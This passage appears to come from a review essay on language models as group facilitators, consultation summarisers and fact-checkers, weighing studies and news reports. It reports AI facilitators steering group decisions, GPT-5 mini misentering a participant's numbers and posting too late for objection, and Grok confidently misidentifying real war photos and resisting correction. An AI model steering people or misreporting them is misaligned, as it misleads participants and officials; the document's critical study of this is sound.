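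Without a facilitator, Cal is outnumbered and goes along with the other two. With one, the facilitator recaps the group's two proposals, 40/30/30 and 10/60/30, and asks whether there is a midpoint. The recap is accurate, but it gives Cal's proposal the same standing as one with two supporters. The group agrees on the midpoint, and the women's charity loses 15 points. The consensus score is 100 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the change. If this happened in one in three groups, the charity's average share would fall by five points, about as much as it did in the experiment.

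The recap lowers the women's charity's share in this example only because Cal's proposal is low. If a member of another group wants to give the charity 70, the same kind of recap pulls that group up to 55, and the two shifts cancel out. Anchoring can therefore explain a consistent loss for the charity only if the unusual proposals that facilitators repeat are mostly low.

One of the published transcripts fits the suggested mechanism fairly well. Three people in Study 1 were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. Bear had proposed 40/40/20. Alligator preferred 50/50/0 but offered to change. Gemini's recap mentioned both splits, and nine seconds later Bear offered to move to 50/50. Gemini then repeated the 50/50/0 split in each of its next four messages, and everyone accepted it. However, the group might have settled on 50/50/0 anyway. All three participants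 had favoured animals from the start, and Gemini asked whether anyone wanted to keep a small share for the orphans.

In another transcript, the influence was cruder. GPT-5 mini opened by offering three splits and gave the label "urgent need" to the one that sent half the money to Sudan. The first participant to answer chose it. Later, a participant called Swan asked for 40-40-20, with the 20 going to the rainforest charity, but GPT-5 mini entered 40 for the rainforest and 20 for Sudan. As a result, the average it proposed gave Sudan 45% instead of about 52%. It posted this four seconds before the chat closed, too late for anyone to object. An operator could reduce such errors by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software.

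### How strong the evidence for steering is

Parisi and colleagues describe the steering analysis as exploratory, meaning they didn't plan the test in advance or choose the sample size for it. Nine charities and two strategies allow 18 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance. The researchers mention no correction for this, but the results for the Global Fund for Women would still be significant after a simple one. Dividing 5% by 18 gives a threshold of 0.0028, and both p-values were below 0.001.

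A bigger problem is that the researchers don't state whether they tested individuals or groups. Each charity came up in a third of the rounds, so only about 75 groups discussed the Global Fund for Women under each condition. If the test counted each member's final figure separately, it used about 225 figures per condition, even though most groups ended in near-complete agreement. At the extreme, if all three members of each group gave the same figure, the real margin of error would be √3, or about 1.7, times as large as the test assumes. A p-value of 0.001 would then become about 0.06, which would not pass even the uncorrected threshold.

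The comparison also used only final allocations. The result would look the same as steering if the groups that discussed the charity with a facilitator happened to like it less from the start or to see it next to more popular charities. Subtracting each member's initial allocation from their final one would remove most of this problem.

The shifts were larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more, which Parisi and colleagues take as a sign of anchoring. But chance differences between groups would also be larger for those charities, so the pattern could reflect either anchoring or chance.

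The summarising facilitator caused the smaller of the two shifts, which also suggests that recaps weren't the main cause. The principles facilitator mostly asked people for reasons or checked that they really agreed, which could disadvantage a charity whose work is harder to describe than, say, building homes for orphans. In one unfacilitated chat, a participant objected that the women's charity was "too vague for me". This explanation is speculative, but it fits the relative sizes of the two shifts better than anchoring does.

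The experiment gives a good reason to look for steering but doesn't establish how large it is or what causes it. The finding for the Global Fund for Women comes from a single model. All three models were small, fast versions from 2025, run without extended reasoning. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes like the one with Swan's numbers, but they may be just as likely to repeat an unusual proposal. The payout rule may have made steering easier, since it rewarded groups for agreeing on almost any split.

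An unusual view can gain weight in written consensus too. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine at first represented majorities and minorities in proportion, but tended to over-weight minority views after the critique round. Summaries, by contrast, often under-represent them.

### Feeling included and taking part

Parisi and colleagues say in their abstract that participants gave inclusion as their primary reason for preferring a facilitator. This is true only when the responses for the two facilitators are combined (196 mentions). For each facilitator separately, another reason was more common. Many people said that the facilitator made sure everyone was heard, but the transcripts don't show more equal participation. The variance in turns was about the same in all three conditions, and the humans took slightly fewer turns when a facilitator was present.

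Participation was already fairly equal without a facilitator. Each person took about five turns per round, and a variance of 2.2 means that members typically differed from their group's average by only about one and a half turns. Participants may also have valued the extra attention a quiet member's point gets when a facilitator repeats it, which doesn't add to that member's turn count.

Participants also rated after each round how far they felt heard and understood, and those ratings were no higher with a facilitator. The researchers claim that people reported more trust in the process with a facilitator, but none of the survey questions they list are about trust. The safest reading is that people who liked the facilitator often said they did so because it included everyone, but neither the turn counts nor the ratings show an improvement.

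A facilitator can get people who would otherwise stay silent to contribute. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran 281 groups of five through a task much like the hiring experiment, except that members chose between three cities instead of three job candidates. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with a GPT-4o facilitator, compared with 39% of the groups without one. This is probably partly because GPT-4o addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages. Some participants found this helpful, but one said it "singled me out".

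### Human and LLM facilitators compared

The charity experiment had no human facilitators, so it can't show whether a person would have steered the groups less. In 70 of Alsobay and colleagues' groups, a sixth participant acted as facilitator, with the same basic instructions as GPT-4o. Every member contributed a new fact in 47% of these groups, a smaller share than with GPT-4o. The human facilitators' messages averaged nine words, against 79 for GPT-4o, and participants found the human facilitators less distracting.

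Neither human facilitators nor GPT-4o improved the groups' decisions. Groups chose the best city 31% of the time without a facilitator, 30% with a human and 23% with GPT-4o, and these differences could easily be chance. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with no training in facilitation, so the study doesn't show how an LLM compares with a professional.

LLMs and people also differ on when a facilitator should step in. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked ten experts in computational social science and six open models to read excerpts of six comments and judge whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour, do both or stay out. Most experts preferred to stay out in a large majority of cases, while the models chose to intervene much more often, usually with encouragement.

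The gap was widest in 36 excerpts where no expert agreed with the majority of the models. For these, 61.3% of the experts' labels were "no intervention", compared with 5.6% of the models'. Because the researchers picked these excerpts for extreme disagreement, the percentages don't describe how the models behave in general. Many of the excerpts, such as greetings or someone managing turns, contained almost nothing to respond to.

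The more serious errors involved hostility. In a debate about gender roles, one user aimed a crude description of pregnancy at another. All ten experts and two of the models chose to discourage this, but three models chose to encourage it. Tsirmpas and colleagues suspect that those three models responded to the exchange of arguments and overlooked the tone.

The models were older and mostly small, and the experts also disagreed with one another, so their views are not a ground truth. When the task was to predict where the original facilitators had spoken, some of the same models hardly ever intervened, so how readily a model intervenes depends on the model and the task. The principles facilitator in the charity experiment does seem to intervene too readily, however. In groups that mostly agreed before they began, it diagnosed a problem in more than half of its checks, most often premature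 or unexplained agreement.

### Trying to change how people behave

An early study suggests that polite, sensible messages from a facilitator may not achieve much with a hostile participant. In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 20 heated Reddit threads and had paid participants play the user whose comment needed moderating. Each participant exchanged three turns with a model and then rated it. GPT-4 did best with a prompt that told it to acknowledge people's frustration, question their arguments and suggest better ways to make their point.

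Participants found GPT-4's feedback specific and fair. They gave it lower ratings for making them more cooperative or respectful, and outside observers who read the same conversations rated these effects lower still. The participants were role-playing, with instructions to imitate the original speaker's attitude and not to be afraid of obscenity, so some of their stubbornness may have been acted. Cho and colleagues also had no human moderators for comparison, and people may be just as hard to persuade when the moderator is human.

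### Guarding against steering

One safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, as the platform in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) does for most AI interventions in live discussions. When its software flags a comment as possibly toxic, a human supervisor decides whether to step in. This kind of supervision should catch an AI facilitator that encourages an abusive user. It is less likely to catch one that steers the group, because a supervisor has no reason to block an accurate recap of two proposals.

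Operators could make recaps safer by including the number of people who support each proposal. To test whether steering remains, they could choose which options to examine in advance, randomly assign some groups to have no facilitator, and compare the groups' decisions. If decisions typically vary by 15 points from group to group, an operator needs about 140 groups with a facilitator and 140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift. That is nearly twice the number of groups that discussed the Global Fund for Women under each condition in the charity experiment.

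## Hallucination about what participants said: summaries of public consultations

If a facilitator misreports a live chat, participants can object, but a summary of a public consultation mostly goes to officials who took no part in it and may not notice a mistake. Polis is useful for studying these errors because it records how people voted on each statement as well as what they wrote, so researchers can check a summary against those records.

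### Polis without a language model

A Polis conversation opens with a question, such as what should change in a town. Participants can write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. About 90% only vote. The software arranges the votes in a table with one row per person and one column per statement. It then places people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into opinion groups. Its report lists the statements that best separate the groups and the ones that all groups support.

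None of this requires the software to read the statements. It may group people badly, but it can't invent a view, because a participant or an organiser wrote every opinion in the report. But the report stays close to the raw data. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) notes that an analyst needs dozens of hours to turn such a report into something a mayor could use.

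### The first experiments with a model

Small and colleagues came from Anthropic and the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis. They gave Anthropic's model Claude the data from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part.

Claude sorted the statements into topics that matched the team's own analysis, but its summaries were weaker. The first version could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the researchers had it summarise the statements in batches and merge the results. It wrote that one opinion group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". A reader would probably conclude that this group wasn't worried about opioids. The researchers' example of a clearer wording was that the group mostly agreed with statements expressing concern, which means nearly the opposite.

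A later version could process the whole conversation at once, and its output was more specific. For example, it described one group as leaning towards treating addiction as a health issue and the other towards harsher sentences. Small and colleagues call this a marked improvement, but they judged it by reading the output and didn't count errors.

They also had Claude write statements that both groups might support, but they never put the statements to a vote. One included the line "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". A majority would probably support that line, but a town council would learn very little from it.

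In another experiment, Small and colleagues asked a language model to predict missing votes from each person's other votes. In a large conversation, most people vote on fewer than 100 of several thousand statements, so over 90% of the table of votes is empty. The model's predictions were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. But calibration is an average, and the errors may fall mostly on people who combine opinions in ideologically unusual ways. Small and colleagues raise this risk and reject any use of predicted votes to replace participants.

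A newer model also made many mistakes about individuals. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had GPT-4.1 read interviews with 90 people and predict their positions on two policies. Its predictions matched their survey answers only 82% of the time, even though the interviewer had asked about both policies.

Small and colleagues advised having the model cite specific comments, having a person review the summaries and showing drafts to participants. They also warned that a model's political bias could affect what it emphasises. When Claude voted on the Bowling Green statements, its votes were closer to those of the more progressive group, though this doesn't show that its summaries favoured that group. The paper was an early description of the problem, used models that are now several generations old, and did not establish how often summaries go wrong.

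### Four ways to misreport a group

Suppose a town asks residents whether to close its high street to cars. A summary could misreport them in four ways:

- It could invent a view, for instance by reporting that residents want a free shuttle bus when nobody mentioned one.
- It could credit a view to the wrong group, for instance by attributing the cyclists' proposal for a weekend closure to the shopkeepers.
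- It could overstate agreement by claiming that "residents support the closure" when 55% of them do.
- It could omit a minority view, such as that of disabled residents who need a car to reach the shops.

Only the invented view is hallucination in the narrow sense, but all four errors mislead the council about its residents. An omission is the hardest to notice because the summary contains no false sentence to find.

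A view can also disappear before anyone summarises it if a moderator rejects the statement that expresses it. In the 2018 Bowling Green data, human moderators had removed 289 of 896 statements. Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024), in *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*, gave the same job to Mixtral, an open model. Their figures imply that, with the best prompt, it rejected only about 50 of those 289, along with about 36 of the 607 that the humans had kept. Mixtral judged each statement separately, so it could not recognise duplicates, which Polis moderators also remove. Newer models can read the whole list at once and would probably do better.

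### An accurate summary that leaves people out

Suppose the high street consultation collects 100 statements, with 88 in favour of the closure and 12 against.

| Viewpoint (illustrative) | Statements | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| For: cleaner air | 26 | Yes |
| For: safer for children | 22 | Yes |
| For: more room for cafés | 18 | Yes |
| For: less noise | 14 | Yes |
| For: easier cycling | 8 | Yes |
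| Against: disabled people need car access | 5 | No |
| Against: shops need daytime deliveries | 4 | No |
| Against: traffic will move to side streets | 3 | No |

The summary has five sentences, one for each reason in favour of the closure. All five are true, including "Many residents expect cleaner air". If faithfulness is measured as the share of sentences that the participants' statements support, the summary scores five out of five. Its coverage, the share of distinct viewpoints that it represents, is only five out of eight, or about 63%, because it omits all three viewpoints against the closure.

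Counting statements instead of viewpoints makes the summary look better, because 88 of the 100 statements match a sentence in it. Adding a sixth sentence, "some residents raised concerns about access", would technically cover another viewpoint, but the council still wouldn't learn that some people could no longer get to the shops.

### How well models cover minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this on a larger scale. The researchers collected written opinions from 3,000 people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion. They also rated how informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking the summary was.

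The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to imitate these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models. Overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini, so the choice of model made a modest difference. Scores rose as the models received more opinions but levelled off at about 100, which is a poor sign for consultations that collect thousands.

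To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, the summaries represented people who said their opinion differed less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on the rescaled ratings, or about 0.6 of a point on the original five-point scale. On AI, the gap was about 0.02 on the rescaled ratings.

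They also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, regardless of how the writers saw their own opinions. These opinions scored 0.03 lower on average for tariffs and 0.04 lower for AI. Randomly chosen sets of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

But the judge might explain part of them. DeliberationJudge's scores correlate with human ratings at only about 0.48 (1 would be perfect), and it may give lower scores to opinions with unusual wording, even when the summary covers them. The random sets can't rule this out. The human ratings have a weakness too, because the raters' own opinions weren't among those summarised. A low rating could just mean that nobody in the sample shared the rater's view.

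The study also uses "minority" loosely. One person who claimed a minority opinion had written that more data on tariffs is needed, which is not a rare view. Fewer than 10% of the people picked out by either method were picked out by both. Both methods found a gap even though they differ so much, which makes it more likely that models do neglect minority views, but the study doesn't show how often summaries leave a view out entirely.

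### Sensemaker in Bowling Green

Bowling Green and the surrounding Warren County held another Polis conversation in early 2025, and this time a language model wrote part of the report. Over about a month, 7,890 residents produced 3,940 ideas and gave 1,034,868 responses, according to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*. That is about 131 responses per person, so roughly 97% of possible responses were missing. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's incubator Jigsaw, used Gemini models to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and summarise them.

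Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* describes a process in which Gemini sorts the statements into topics and subtopics, summarises the themes in each subtopic, and then writes an overview from those summaries. Separately, the software uses the vote counts to find statements with high agreement or disagreement.

Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* explains that the themes come from the text of the statements, not the votes, and that the overview doesn't draw on the sections about agreement and disagreement. An idea can therefore appear in the overview because many people wrote about it, even if most voters rejected it. The percentages are also easy to misread. "Arts and Culture (17%)" means that 17% of the statements were about the topic, not that 17% of residents cared about it or supported anything.

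The published report has some of this ambiguity. Its AI-written summary on equity and inclusion, on the site of the design studio Polygraph, describes the conversation as "centered on" supporting immigrant and refugee integration, among other themes. A reader learns what people wrote about but not whether they agreed. According to Claude, immigration was one of the issues that divided the two opinion groups in the 2018 conversation.

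The arts summary goes further and begins with the claim that the conversation "showed strong support", as quoted in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*. The votes may well support this claim, but if Gemini wrote the sentence in the way that Jigsaw documents, it did not see the votes. The vote results are elsewhere in the report, which highlights the ideas with the most agreement and those with mixed opinions.

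Sensemaker also leaves statements with fewer than 20 votes out of its sections on agreement and disagreement. This stops it from presenting two people's approval as broad support, but it may also omit a minority view that few people saw.

The published evidence of success mostly concerns satisfaction. Jigsaw reports that 90% of the local leaders it surveyed better understood what the community wanted, and Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that 83% of surveyed residents expected the report to lead to a better plan. Neither figure would show whether the summaries omitted views, since a leader who never saw a view wouldn't notice its absence. Jigsaw says it checked Sensemaker's summaries for hallucinations by hand and with models, but its documentation gives no error rate.

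People were involved between the report and the county's decisions. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how eight volunteer groups reviewed the public feedback and combined it with their own ideas before recommending anything. The plan includes developing the riverfront, which the county's leader said had over 80% positive feedback. Even a perfect summary would have given these groups only the views of the participants, who made up about 5% of the county's residents.

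### Checks and their limits

The most obvious check is to link each claim to the statements behind it, so that readers can see whether anybody said it. This helps most against invented views. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about the same set of documents and found hallucinations in 2 of 15 answers from NotebookLM, which cites its sources, and in 10 of 25 from ChatGPT and Gemini. The difference could be chance with so few answers, and the citations didn't prevent every error. Links don't help with omissions. All five sentences in the high street summary, for example, would link to real statements.

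Links may still make a process more acceptable. Participants interviewed for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) thought AI was a good fit for civic decisions, but only with evidence trails, credible oversight and ways to question the outcome.

Comparing a summary with participants' votes can expose overstated agreement and views credited to the wrong group. Ordinary software can count the votes, but it needs to count each opinion group separately. Suppose 84 of the 88 people in one group and one of the 12 in the other agree with a statement. Overall, 85% of participants agree, but a summary that calls the statement common ground would be wrong because the smaller group rejects it by 11 to 1. This check isn't available for the many consultations that collect only written comments.

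Returning a draft to participants can catch all four errors, because people know what they meant. The Habermas Machine does this with groups of about five. This is harder with thousands of people, because each still has to come back and read the draft. *Habermolt* (2026) makes the general point that AI speeds up the mediator's work without reducing participants' effort. A high approval rating can also mislead. If everyone in the high street example approves the summary when it includes their own reason, it gets 88% approval. Organisers would learn more by asking what is missing and comparing the answers across opinion groups.

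A second model can check a summary for omissions. Small and colleagues suggested having it rate how well the summary represents each statement, then showing a human editor the lowest-rated statements. General-purpose models haven't been good at this kind of rating. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, their correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.4 on any quality, and the best model averaged about 0.20 overall, compared with 0.48 for DeliberationJudge. The low correlations partly reflect differences between people, because only one person rated each item. Newer models may also do better.

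Even a mediocre judge can help decide what a human should read, but its average score is less reliable. In the high street example, the 12 opposing statements would make up only 12% of the average, though they should rank near the top of a list of the worst-represented statements.

### Revealing agreement or writing it

Some of these errors would disappear if the model never wrote the group's opinion. On this view, AI should help people find agreement among positions that humans wrote, as Polis does. Participants then vote on the exact words that officials will read. Enríquez and colleagues similarly argue that AI can summarise and cluster opinions without generating conclusions on participants' behalf, although a summary can easily become a conclusion.

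Critics of the Habermas Machine say that a text everyone accepts may not reflect real agreement. A critic in Communications of the ACM asks whether the machine only finds "a linguistic compromise" without addressing the underlying tensions. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the machine's designers built it to move people towards agreement and then treated agreement as evidence of success.

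The designers' choices also affect which statement wins. In *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, Pearce quotes the scholars Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who point out that different settings would select different statements as the most representative. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises the machine's voting rule because it can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority, and argues for a rule that guarantees minorities some influence.

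Tessler and colleagues reply that tools like Polis have trouble with the content of what people write and may miss their reasons. Two people can vote for the same statement for opposite reasons, or reject each other's statements while sharing a position that neither has written down. A model that reads their explanations might find that position. Designers can also change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method that produces several statements instead of one, to represent different perspectives.

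Revealing agreement isn't neutral either. Organisers usually write the first statements in a Polis conversation, moderators remove some of the others, and an algorithm selects which ones each person sees. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that technologists like the makers of Polis also promote a particular idea of democracy.

The case for human-written statements is strongest when officials want to know what residents think. A generated sentence is shorter and easier to read, but it can misstate residents' views in ways that a resident's own sentence, printed with its votes, can't. When a group is looking for a compromise, the best one may be one that nobody has written yet, and a model can usefully draft it as long as participants vote on the draft and know that a machine wrote it. Small and colleagues worried that labelling statements as machine-written would change how people vote,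 and one of their suggestions was to reveal a statement's origin to each person immediately after they have voted on it.

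## Hallucination about facts: Grok as a fact-checker in threads on X

Officials can check a consultation summary against what the participants wrote, but when a model makes claims about the world, readers have to find the evidence themselves, often in the middle of an argument. The largest example of a model used this way is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. Users have been able to tag it in replies since March 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025). Many ask it whether a post is true and treat its answer as settling who is right.

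Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a 10% sample of fact-checking requests to Grok from January and February 2026. It contained 47,899 requests that used one of a few stock English phrases, which implies about 8,000 a day. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. A model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, since users also tag Grok to mock a poster.

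Most of Grok's replies reach very few people. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that the median reply got 44 views and no likes. Most of the harm comes from the few replies that spread.

### How Grok arrives at an answer

Grok can draw on its training, web searches and recent posts on X. When the Irish broadcaster RTÉ asked how it verifies images, Grok replied that it relies on "pattern recognition from training data, cross-references, and artifact spotting", and that it searches posts on X in real time (*Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*). A chatbot's account of how it works isn't reliable evidence, but this one is consistent with how Bobek and colleagues describe the system.

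All three sources are weaker for breaking news. The training text ends before the event, and a search finds little because reporters haven't confirmed much yet. X has plenty of posts about it, but many are from people who are guessing or lying. If the model answers anyway, it may mistake the event for an older one that looks similar. Users repeat its mistakes in new posts, which Grok could then find and use in later answers.

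Grok gave conflicting answers about a video filmed after a strike on a girls' school in Minab during the 2026 war in Iran. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found that Grok placed the video in Peshawar in 2014, in Kabul in 2021 and, correctly, in Minab in 2026, each time with high confidence. When users accused it of lying, Grok replied that it was "just updating on verification".

### Three documented errors

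In July 2025, an account with nearly two million followers posted a photo of a girl begging for food in Gaza. When a user asked Grok to verify it, Grok replied that the photo showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq on 10 August 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the image to the Associated Press, whose photographer had taken it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. By then many users had repeated Grok's answer to dismiss the photo as misinformation, and some argued that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. The exact date, though false, probably made the answer more convincing.

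A few days later, Grok made a similar mistake about an Agence France-Presse (AFP) photo of a malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza, saying it was taken in Yemen. Users accused the newspaper Libération, which had published the photo, of manipulation. The problem isn't unique to Grok. According to Al-Monitor (2025), Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the photo in Yemen, even though it was trained partly on AFP articles.

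The second case followed the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, which killed 15 people. A verified video showed a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wresting a gun from one of the attackers. Grok described it as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree and suggested that it might be staged, according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). It also said that footage of another scene from the attack came from a cyclone, and corrected this only after a user told it to re-evaluate. Information Age reports that Grok's answers about Ahmed also gradually improved after users had repeatedly corrected it. xAI sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" when AFP asked it for comment.

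In the third case, attempts to correct Grok failed. In March 2026, after Israeli strikes on Tehran, a real video showed fire running along the drainage canals of a city boulevard. Grok wrongly identified it as a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway. Users posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Grok to revise its answer in line with a Community Note, a correction written by users. Grok's reply repeated the error and described the Persian signs in the video as edited. A few days earlier, Musk had encouraged people to fact-check posts with Grok.

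### How often Grok gets it wrong

Journalists mostly write about Grok's wrong answers, so their coverage can't show how common errors are. *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), a study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es and the University of Jaén, gives a better estimate. It compared 317 of Grok's verdicts on viral posts about the 2026 football World Cup with Maldita.es' own checks.

| Grok's verdicts on World Cup posts | Number | Correct |
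|---|---|---|
| Written claims | 72 | 95.8% |
| Images and videos | 245 | 49.4% |
| All | 317 | 59.9% |

Of the remaining verdicts, 85 were wrong and 42 partly right. In 81 of these 127 cases, Grok failed to recognise that an image or video was AI-generated or digitally altered. In the three news cases, it made the opposite mistake and rejected real images. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of posts, and a forum that mostly argued about written claims would see far fewer errors. Other chatbots may be better at spotting fakes. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly called an altered photo of a White House dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence.

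The World Cup posts were probably harder than average, because they were viral items that fact-checkers had chosen to check. A few posts also attracted many of the replies, and when Maldita.es gave each item equal weight, the share of correct answers rose to 66.8%. But Grok did not get noticeably better after Maldita.es published its check of an item. British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) also got misinformation from several chatbots both before and after publishing articles on the claims.

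*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compares Grok's verdicts with those of human fact-checkers and gives a more favourable picture. In the first version of the study, which covered 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less than they agreed with one another (64.0%). Versions of Grok accessed through the API did better, and their difference from the humans was not significant. Wack and Warren cite a newer version of the study, with 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers, in which the figures were 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the humans.

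Grok's 57.9% agreement is about what another professional fact-checker would have reached. Because fact-checkers disagree with one another this often, even a perfect judge would disagree with at least one of them on many posts, so the remaining 42.1% is not Grok's error rate. With 188 posts, the margin of error is roughly seven percentage points either way, so Grok could be somewhat worse or better than a professional. The study tested Grok-3, which is now an old model.

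Wack and Warren's data also count in Grok's favour. Of the posts that got a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true, so it wasn't confirming or debunking everything. Perplexity, a rival chatbot, checked a sample of these verdicts and, where it could reach a conclusion, agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share a mistake, as Grok and Le Chat did.

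Readers often cannot easily check an answer. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no support.

### What other error rates measure

Error rates for other models can look much worse or much better than Grok's because they measure different things. In a May 2026 study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so an answer with every fact right could still fail because of its sources.

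Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error. This is also a share of answers rather than claims, and a long answer has more chances to include a mistake. If each answer made ten separate claims and each claim had a 4.4% chance of being wrong, about 36% of answers would contain an error. The error rate per claim matters more to someone who wants a yes or no on a single post.

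The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it counts the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

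A hallucination rate of 59% means that a model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose a model with this rate answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 30, it answers about 18 wrongly and declines to answer 12. A second model that answers only 50 correctly but has a rate of 4% gives two wrong answers and declines 48 times. The first model answers more questions correctly, but the second would be safer as a fact-checker, at least if people in a thread can accept "I don't know".

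Grok seldom tells users that the evidence is unclear. Of the posts for which Wack and Warren recovered a reply, Grok declined to judge only 2.1% and gave a mixed verdict on another 20.0%. In the first hours after a shooting or an air strike, declining would often be the right response. When Maldita.es asked Grok 278 times whether something was real, Grok replied only 107 times, but readers can't tell from a missing reply that the evidence is unclear.

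### Who asks, about whom, and who believes the answer

Renault and colleagues found that users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true of Perplexity. Users from both parties more often question posts by Republicans, and both chatbots more often rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

The last finding could reflect bias in the models, but it matches earlier research in which professional fact-checkers and ordinary people did the rating. The Republican posts people ask about may simply be less accurate. Testing the models for bias would require posts of equal accuracy from both sides. When both chatbots rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other false. Each side in an argument could therefore sometimes get a favourable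 ruling by choosing which chatbot to ask.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by the chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. Grok is less useful as a fact-checker if many people distrust it from the start, even if its fact-checks are good.

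Other experiments are less encouraging. According to *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a model's fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes two experiments in which AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both. The experiments date from the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, before Grok existed, so they show how people react to the label "AI" more than to today's chatbots.

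### Who instructs the referee

xAI can change Grok's behaviour in every thread at once by editing the operator's instructions, known as the system prompt. Two episodes in 2025 showed what such a change can do. In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" of the prompt. Musk had promoted the claim himself, as Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* points out.

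In July, xAI updated Grok's instructions so that it would not avoid "politically incorrect" claims and would treat media viewpoints as biased. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the posts and promised to block hate speech. Shortly before, Musk had announced plans to rebuild Grok because it had become too politically correct.

Both episodes were obvious to users. The instruction to treat the media as biased is more worrying for fact-checking, because most confirmed reports of an event come from the media. A model that discounts them could give more weight to posts on X, and its replies would still look normal. Musk has also publicly criticized Grok's sources, telling it "Your sourcing is terrible" when it cited the liberal watchdog Media Matters.

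These episodes prove that xAI can bias Grok, but not that it has biased Grok's verdicts on posts. Renault and colleagues studied February to September 2025, which includes both changes, and Grok still rated Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Without the changes, the gap might have been larger. Grok's verdicts on posts may also lean differently from its answers to policy questions. Outsiders could test for bias by submitting the same claims every week, half of them helpful to each party, and checking whether the verdicts shift after an update.

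### Community Notes, and notes that a model writes

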